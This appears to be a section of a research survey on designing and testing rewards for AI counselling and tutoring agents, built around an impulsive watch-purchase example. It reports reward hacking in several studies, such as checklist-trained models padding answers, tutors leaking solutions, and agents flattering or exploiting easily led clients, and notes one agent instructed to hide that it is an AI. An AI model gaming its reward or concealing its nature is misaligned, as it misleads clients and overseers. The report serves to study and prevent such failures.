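Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance between two rewards limits how much worse a policy trained on one can do when judged by the other. The limit contains a factor K, which grows when the sample gives little weight to the transitions the trained policies make. With a uniform sample, K can be as large as the number of actions times the square of the number of states. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10⁴⁷⁰ different replies of 100 tokens, so the guarantee is useless for dialogue unless the developer already knows roughly what the trained policy will say.

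EPIC also evaluates rewards on impossible transitions, because it draws S and S′ separately. In dialogue, one such transition could be a turn that begins in a conversation about a watch and ends in one about a dishwasher. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that learned rewards are inaccurate on inputs so far from their training data.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, avoid this by taking account of how states actually follow one another. Their distances use a function c that removes shaping and averages over the possible next states, so that only the expected reward of each action counts. They then divide by the size of the result, n, and compare:

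$$d(R_1,R_2)=m\!\left(\frac{c(R_1)}{n(c(R_1))},\ \frac{c(R_2)}{n(c(R_2))}\right),$$

where m is an ordinary measure of distance. The result is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. A small STARC distance guarantees a small worst-case loss, and a large one guarantees that some change of policy would look like an improvement by one reward and be a substantial loss by the other. EPIC does not offer that second guarantee. In 49,152 comparisons in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for EPIC.

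Those environments had 32 states and four actions. Estimates were much rougher in a simulated robot arm with continuous movement. The estimated distance was 0.90 between two equivalent rewards, whose true distance is 0, and 1.71 between opposite rewards. Skalse and colleagues still ranked the rewards correctly, but a developer could not have used the estimated distance as a safety limit. In counselling, the calculation would also need samples of how clients answer each reply, so faults in the simulated user would affect the estimate.

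Both methods also need the true reward for every transition in the sample, which counsellors cannot easily supply. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends distances for datasets that already contain true rewards. Gleave and colleagues suggest training a stand-in on a large set of human judgements, but one trained on supervisors' judgements would itself be a learned reward that needs testing. For a counselling agent, the practical substitute is the correlation between the reward and experts' scores within each message, recalculated on replies from each new version of the policy.

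### Testing under pressure

Best-of-N selection can show, before training, whether a reward breaks down under optimisation. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) gives a procedure that would also suit counselling. A model wrote up to 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and human graders scored them. The researchers repeatedly drew n proofs at random, used an automatic evaluator to select one, and averaged the human scores of the selected proofs. They compared this average with the score of the average proof and with the score of the best possible choice. Human graders need to score each proof only once, because the same scores can be reused for every value of n.

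The developer has to raise N far enough to detect the harm. In the watch example, the mean professional score for the client's favourite of four replies is 6.44, still above its starting value, but with eight replies it drops to 5.01. A developer who stopped at four would have approved a reward that does harm at eight.

Even with a large N, sampling covers only replies that the starting model produces fairly often. If that model writes a certain flattering phrase once in a million replies, sixteen samples will almost never contain it, but reinforcement learning can make the phrase common if it gets a high reward. Testing therefore has to continue during training.

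Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that agreement measured before training can quickly become outdated. They trained small models on medical checklists, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and three stronger models as referees. Before training, GPT-4o-mini matched the referees' majority on 83% of criteria. Early in training, all three referees rejected 39% of the criteria it newly credited, and by the end they rejected 65%. Often GPT-4o-mini had given credit when a reply met only one of a criterion's two requirements. With a better grader, which started at 92% agreement, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

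Judges who compared the answers without a checklist still preferred the untrained model to the one trained with the better grader. Training had made answers more complete, as the checklists required, but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found an even larger gap. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on medical checklists raised its HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physicians' criteria kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0, and its answers became four times as long. Given only the prompt "My baby has a fever", the model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text.

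Neither study had clinicians score the trained models' answers, so both results depend on scores from stronger language models. The results still show that developers should keep some expert criteria out of training, since the score used in training rose in both studies.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also describes a check that needs no training. The researchers edited answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9, a smaller change than a harmless paraphrase produced. A developer could test the reward for a counselling agent in the same way, by deleting the agent's question about the watch or adding a line of praise.

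Another approach uses ratings collected in advance to predict the effect of optimisation. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, estimate the gain in human-rated quality as

$$\text{gain}\approx A\sqrt{d}+B\,d,$$

where d is the KL divergence from the starting policy. A depends on the covariance between reward and human ratings, and B on whether that relationship weakens among highly rewarded replies. For the watch, A is 2.48 and B is −1.73. At β = 5, where d is about 0.09, the formula predicts a professional gain of 0.58, close to the real 0.54. At β = 1, it predicts a gain of 0.77, but the professional score actually falls by 1.09.

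That failure is outside the range for which Choi and colleagues offer predictions. They checked the formula only up to d = 0.10, and even choosing the client's favourite of two replies moves the watch policy to about d = 0.15. In their own small training run, the real gain was about half the predicted one. A developer can use the method to help decide whether gentle training is worth trying, but not to find the point where harder training becomes harmful.

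### An order of tests for the purchase agent

For an agent that talks to clients about impulsive purchases, it makes sense to start with the tests that take little effort and have supervisors review only the rewards that pass.

1. Edit about 100 replies and score them again. The reward should fall clearly when an edit removes the question about what the client hopes the purchase will change, or adds encouragement to buy. A paraphrase should hardly move it. If praise raises the reward more than losing the question lowers it, the developer should fix the reward before asking supervisors for help.

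2. Have supervisors score several replies to each of about 50 client messages, without knowing where the replies came from. The messages should include the client's finances in some cases and leave them out in others, and some replies should appear twice. Nine supervisors per reply would be better than three. Their scores show what the panel agrees on and which replies to treat as tied.

3. Test the reward on those replies, first in pairs and then in sets of five. The sets should contain warm, well-written approval as well as brush-offs, because a reward that rejects only brush-offs will look accurate. The developer should report results within each message and count separately how many of the replies that supervisors failed the reward also ranks low.

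4. Draw 16 replies per message from the starting model, have supervisors score all of them, and plot the supervisors' average score for the winners as N rises from 1 to 16. If the curve turns down, the reward is unsafe for training beyond that point and probably needs changing. If it keeps rising, a short training run is reasonable.

5. During that run, save several versions of the agent and give supervisors a fresh sample of replies from each, along with criteria that played no part in the reward. The sample should include clients who plainly want permission to buy, and notes that describe some of them as easily led, since an agent that exploits only these clients can still improve on average. Training should stop when the supervisors' scores fall for any group of clients, even if the reward is still rising.

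## Putting professional standards into the reward

If these tests show that the agent earns more reward for approving of the watch, the developer has to change what the reward measures. The reward could score how the agent works, as a supervisor with a fidelity scale would. Or it could still depend on a result, such as a satisfied client or a solved problem, but with a penalty for improper ways of getting there. Researchers have tried both approaches in counselling and teaching, so far with simulated clients and students.

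### Rewarding a counsellor's reasoning

In *MIThinker*, Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write a counsellor's private thoughts before each reply in motivational interviewing. In each thought, the model assesses the client's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotion and trust, then chooses a strategy, such as an open question or a reflection. A larger model, such as GPT-4o, uses the thought to write the reply.

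Transcripts do not record what counsellors were thinking. The researchers therefore took 110 good sessions from a public collection of staged demonstrations, and had a language model work backwards from each reply to thoughts that could have led to it. They kept a thought if it helped GPT-4o write something closer to the counsellor's actual reply. The small model first learned to imitate these reference thoughts, then trained by reinforcement learning on the reward

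$$R = R_{\text{format}} + \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6} m_i + \sigma(f).$$

R_format is 1 if the thought contains all the required parts and 0 if not. Each m corresponds to either the strategy or one of the five assessments of the client, and is 1 if that item matches the reference thought. The last term applies the logistic function σ to a score f from a general reward model for good reasoning.

This reward doesn't depend on the client's satisfaction. If the reference thought specified an open question about the watch, a thought that specified advice instead would lose a sixth of a point, however much the client wanted advice. The loss is small, since the total can reach 3. Experts also judged the reference thoughts' assessments of the client accurate only 71% to 79% of the time.

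In simulated sessions, GPT-4o used 0.28 reflections per question on its own and 1.17 when given the trained model's thoughts, compared with an average of 1.28 in the collection's good human sessions. The share of replies consistent with motivational interviewing rose from 84% to 95%. Imitation produced most of the improvement, since the agent had already reached 1.11 and 93% before reinforcement learning.

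### Rewarding progress through a session

A reward can also follow the structure of a whole session. Zhang, An and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSAGE*, divided a first session of cognitive behavioural therapy into eleven stages, from greeting the client to asking for feedback. (The system is unrelated to the SAGE simulator.) At each turn, the policy picks one of seven intentions, such as offering support, clarifying or identifying unhelpful thoughts, and GPT-4o-mini writes a reply to match. The session moves on when the client's answer meets the stage's goal or the stage reaches its turn limit. The reward at turn t is

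$$R_t = \alpha\,\text{Rel}_t + (1-\alpha)\,\text{SDC}_t - \lambda T_t.$$

Rel estimates how well the reply follows from what the client said and serves the stage's goal. SDC measures self-disclosure by counting first-person pronouns and mentions of personal subjects such as family and work. T is the number of turns spent in the stage. The researchers set α to 0.5 and λ to 0.001, so even the tenth turn in a stage lowers the reward by only 0.01.

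With simulated anxious clients, the trained policy scored 0.85 for meeting the stage goals, compared with 0.77 when the system picked intentions at random. Training had less effect on self-disclosure, which was 0.65 with the trained policy and 0.61 with random intentions. An agent given the current stage's goal but no intention scored 0.49 on self-disclosure. Most of the gain in disclosure therefore came from having varied intentions rather than from learning when to use them.

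In *When Clients Stop Following*, Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called STREAMS with resistant clients. Each client has a cognitive conceptualisation diagram, a chart therapists use to link a person's history and core beliefs to their automatic thoughts, feelings and behaviour. If the counsellor's reply seems to confirm one of these beliefs, the client becomes defensive. A client who believes that others always judge them might withdraw after a lecture about the watch.

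STREAMS has a small model that chooses among 15 strategies, including clarification, confrontation and encouragement, and a larger one that writes the reply. Reinforcement learning trains the choice of strategy with these rewards:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Client's mood improves | up to +1 |
| Client's mood worsens | down to −1 |
| Session moves forward a stage | +0.5 |
| Session moves forward while mood is above 70 out of 100 | +2.5 |
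| Each step away from the current stage | −0.1 |

The stages come from professional practice, but the reward for completing them depends heavily on mood. The next step forward would earn 2.5 points if encouraging the purchase had lifted the client's mood above 70, but only 0.5 if exploration had left it below 70. A developer who copied this design could therefore reintroduce the reward mismatch through the part of the reward meant to prevent it.

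### Learning from preferred replies

Developers can also show the model pairs of replies and train it to prefer the better one. In *The Thinking Therapist*, Tahir (2025) tried this with acceptance and commitment therapy, which aims to change how people relate to painful thoughts rather than remove them. An agent rewarded for immediately reducing distress could easily miss that aim.

Tahir generated 100 therapy transcripts with the language model Mistral-Large and kept the 50 that scored highest for fidelity and empathy. Some versions of a 3-billion-parameter model learned only to imitate the transcripts. Others trained with a method called ORPO, which also uses rejected replies. If a model gives a reply probability P, the odds of that reply are P/(1 − P), and ORPO adds the loss

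$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{\text{odds}(y_{\text{chosen}})}{\text{odds}(y_{\text{rejected}})}\right).$$

Suppose the model explores with probability 0.5 and approves with probability 0.1. The odds are 1 and 1/9, so the loss is 0.11 if exploration is the preferred reply and 2.30 if approval is. Training reduces the loss by making the preferred reply more likely relative to the other.

Each version then held 150 sessions with simulated patients. The untrained model scored about 26 to 27 for fidelity, depending on whether it wrote out its reasoning first. Imitation lowered the score to between 22 and 25, while ORPO raised it to between 29 and 30. Empathy scores followed the same order. Tahir suggests that the model learned what the example therapist said from imitation and how to respond from preferences. Tahir also considered using language-model judges as a direct reward, but gave up after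 repeated training failures.

Across sessions, empathy correlated at 0.84 to 0.87 with three parts of the fidelity scale, which is evidence against a simple conflict between following the method and being kind to the client. But the same judge model scored both, so a session that made a good general impression may have scored well on both. The empathy scores also reflect the judge's assessment, not how much clients liked the replies. And training can reverse a correlation, as it does between the client's and the supervisor's scores in the watch example.

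*PSY-STEP* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) generated preferences automatically for a cognitive therapy agent called STEPPER. The agent wrote ten replies at each turn, and GPT-4o scored them from 1 to 5 for following the planned step, empathy and clarity. The researchers averaged the scores and paired the two best replies with the two worst. With averaging, high scores for empathy and clarity can offset a low score for following the plan. A reply that scores 2 for the plan and 5 for both empathy and clarity averages 4.0, and would beat one that scores 4, 4 and 3.

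Preference training changed STEPPER's counselling scores only slightly. On six-point scales, interpersonal effectiveness rose from 5.81 to 5.85, while the use of questions to guide discovery fell from 5.00 to 4.94.

### Penalising a tutor for giving the answer

A tutor can raise a student's score by telling them the answer, much as a counsellor can please a client by approving of the watch. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a 7-billion-parameter tutor on mathematics problems with a simulated student. After each conversation, the student model attempts the problem several times with the conversation still in view. Let r_sol be the share of correct answers. A judge model also checks the conversation four times, twice for giving away the answer and twice for unhelpful teaching. If it passes every check, r_ped is 1; otherwise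 it is 0. The reward is

$$r = r_{\text{sol}} - \lambda\,(1-r_{\text{ped}}).$$

The researchers also tried a hard version, in which any conversation that fails a check earns −λ however well the student does. The table shows results on 500 new problems. A separate reward model, not used in training, scored teaching quality.

| Training | Rise in problems solved (percentage points) | Conversations giving the answer | Teaching score |
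|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| Hard version, λ = 1 | 12.6 | 5.3% | 4.2 |
| Hard version, λ = 1, with private planning | 20.5 | 6.9% | 4.3 |

Without a penalty, the tutor gave away the answer in nine out of ten conversations. With λ = 0.75, it did so in about one in ten, and the student still improved more than twice as much as with the untrained tutor. Professional standards and results can therefore improve together when the starting agent is poor at both. Beyond that point, when the tutor gave away fewer answers, the student generally solved fewer problems, though not at every step. With λ = 1, the tutor gave away 18.4% of answers, more than with λ = 0.75, so small differences in the table may be noise.

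### A weighted sum or a hard constraint

The same choice applies to the watch example. Suppose a checker flags any reply that encourages the purchase. The weighted version subtracts a penalty λ from the client's rating of a flagged reply, and the hard version replaces the rating with −1. As before, β is 1, and the agent initially approves with probability 0.1, explores with probability 0.5 and brushes the client off with probability 0.4.

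The original client rates approval 9, exploration 7 and the brush-off 3. A second client, who wants permission more strongly, rates them 10, 4 and 3. The table shows how often the trained agent approves.

| Reward for a flagged reply | Approval, original client | Approval, second client |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Rating minus 2 | 16.5% | 89.4% |
| Rating minus 4 | 2.6% | 53.3% |
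| Fixed at −1 | under 0.1% | 0.1% |

A penalty that works for the first client fails for the second, and a weighted sum of the two scores has the same weakness. With the earlier weights of 0.6 on the client's rating and 0.4 on the supervisor's score, exploration scored higher than approval for the first client, but for the second client approval scores 6.8 and exploration 6.0. The clients who most want bad advice get the least protection, and these are the users whom agents learned to exploit in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

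A large enough penalty ranks every flagged reply below every unflagged one, as a hard constraint would. Ratings from 1 to 10 differ by at most 9 points, so any penalty above 9 is enough. The tutor's solve rate runs from 0 to 1, so for the tutor any λ above 1 is enough.

The two versions still train the tutor differently when every attempt is bad. Training compares eight conversations about the same problem. If all eight fail a check, the hard version gives them equal rewards, so the tutor learns nothing from them. The weighted version still gives higher rewards to the conversations in which the student solved the problem, which may be the ones that gave the answer most clearly. The hard version is therefore safer, but the tutor may learn more slowly with it. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' results do not settle which is better. Without private planning, the weighted tutor with λ = 1.5 helped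 students more than the hard version while giving away about as many answers. With planning, the hard version did slightly better on both measures.

A hard constraint also depends completely on its checker. Suppose the checker misses one approving reply in 20 because of its wording. These replies start as 0.5% of the total and keep the original client's full rating of 9. After training, they make up 7% of the agent's replies at β = 1 and 97% at β = 0.25.

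Forbidding approval does not ensure good counselling either. The constrained agent still brushes off the second client 23% of the time, because that client rates a brush-off only one point below exploration. If the checker also flagged brush-offs, the agent would explore more than 99% of the time. A developer therefore needs to specify the minimum a good reply must do, as well as what it must avoid.

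### Who judged success

| System | Client or student | Judge of success |
|---|---|---|
| MIThinker (Yang and colleagues) | GPT-4o | A classifier, GPT-4o and counselling experts |
| DeepSAGE (Zhang and colleagues) | GPT-4o-mini | Automatic text measures; six experts reviewed 18 conversations |
| STREAMS (Qin and colleagues) | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 and four therapy practitioners |
| Acceptance and commitment agent (Tahir) | GPT-5-mini | Mistral-Large, fine-tuned on human ratings |
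| STEPPER (Lee and colleagues) | GPT-4o | Scores from simulated sessions, and experts |
| Tutor (Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | The correct answers, another language model and a separate reward model |

No real client or student took part in any of these evaluations. GPT-4o played the clients for MIThinker, wrote many of the counsellor's replies and scored the sessions. Mistral-Large wrote Tahir's training transcripts and later judged the agents trained on them, so its judgements may have been biased towards its own style.

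The practitioners' judgements are more independent but cover less. They gave STREAMS 3.27 out of 5 for effective strategies after imitation alone and 4.23 after reinforcement learning. With GPT-5.4 writing the replies, the trained version scored 4.31, the highest of the six agents they rated. Qin and colleagues say these ratings contradict the automatic judge, which had ranked general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 highest. But the practitioners did not rate those models, and among the six agents they did rate, the automatic judge also gave STREAMS with GPT-5.4 the highest score for cognitive therapy skills.

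### Gaming the standard

A professional standard becomes another proxy reward once a program has to score it, so an agent may learn its surface signs. DeepSAGE's measure of self-disclosure is easy to exploit. A client who writes "I want it, I deserve it and I'm buying it" uses three first-person pronouns but tells the counsellor less than one who writes "Maybe the watch isn't really the point", which has none. Zhang and colleagues also use self-disclosure as one of their measures for comparing systems, so a higher score is weak evidence of better counselling.

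The tutor also took shortcuts. When the penalty was low, it sometimes gave the solution outright or broke it into fragments such as "2+3=?", leaving the student almost nothing to work out. A counselling agent could similarly raise its ratio of reflections to questions by repeating the client's words.

Developers can take steps that reduce the reward from such tricks, though none makes a score impossible to game. Qin and colleagues used a separate classifier to check changes in the client's mood, and Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested for leaked answers with a different family of model from the one used in training. Features that are easy to count may work better as outside checks than as rewards. Before training, a developer could also use a benchmark such as PRMB to test whether the reward detects subtle therapeutic mistakes.

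An agent that really follows the method can still break other parts of the standard. Zhang and colleagues gave DeepSAGE messages about suicidal thoughts, assault and a partner's violence. Every time, it chose to look for unhelpful thoughts, because none of its seven intentions covered a crisis. The researchers say nobody should use the current system with real clients. MIThinker's reply-writing model had instructions not to reveal that it was an AI, and nothing in the reward would discourage that deception. Duties such as honesty and protecting a client in danger need separate rules, so that good technique elsewhere in the session cannot offset a breach.

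### Adherence without better outcomes

Following a method well may not help the client. Webb, DeRubeis and Barber found almost no correlation between therapists' adherence and patients' outcomes, and the simulations give similar reasons for caution. The agent guided by MIThinker used more reflections per question than CAMI, an earlier and slower agent (1.17 against 0.76), but evoked motivation to change in fewer simulated clients (47% against 53%). Among DeepSAGE's simulated depressed clients, estimated distress fell most with a plain chatbot that followed no therapy protocol, although the difference was not statistically reliable.

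One reply is that the human studies compared trained therapists, so they provide little evidence about how much clients benefit when an incompetent agent becomes competent. Before training, GPT-4o asked more than three questions for every reflection, and a supervisor would want to correct that even if further improvements didn't benefit clients.

This suggests treating fidelity as a minimum rather than a target to maximise. On the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, for example, the reward could stop rising at 40 points out of 66, the usual threshold for competence. An agent that scored 60 would then earn the same reward as one that scored 45, and another measure would be needed to choose between them. That could be hindsight feedback, such as whether the client still has their savings a month later. A cap also reduces the incentive to game the scale.

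### Keeping the client's own aims

A reward built from a professional method can also make the agent put the method's goals ahead of the client's. In one case, experts preferred a general-purpose model's reasoning to MIThinker's because MIThinker seemed to focus too much on moving the client towards preparing for change. MIThinker's instructions name a problem behaviour before the conversation begins. If that behaviour were overspending, the agent might use the session to try to change the client's spending when the client wanted to talk about a miserable week.

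Fixed stages create similar pressure. When Zhang and colleagues tested the settings they later adopted for DeepSAGE, 39% of stage changes happened because the conversation reached the turn limit, not because the client had met the goal. Qin and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning made STREAMS apply its strategies too rigidly, since the practitioners gave it only 3.51 out of 5 for progress after resistance.

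Motivational interviewing is also scored on partnership and respect for autonomy, so a developer who rewards only reflections and stages leaves out part of the method. Real clients can say whether they and the agent worked towards the same goal. The developer could use experts' criteria to exclude unacceptable replies, then use the clients' answers to choose among the rest.

The experts' criteria would have to allow for differences between clients. Suppose another client has compared watches for a year, can easily afford this one and asks whether they have overlooked anything. A checker that flagged all encouragement would stop the agent from saying the purchase sounds reasonable, even though a supervisor might well think it does.
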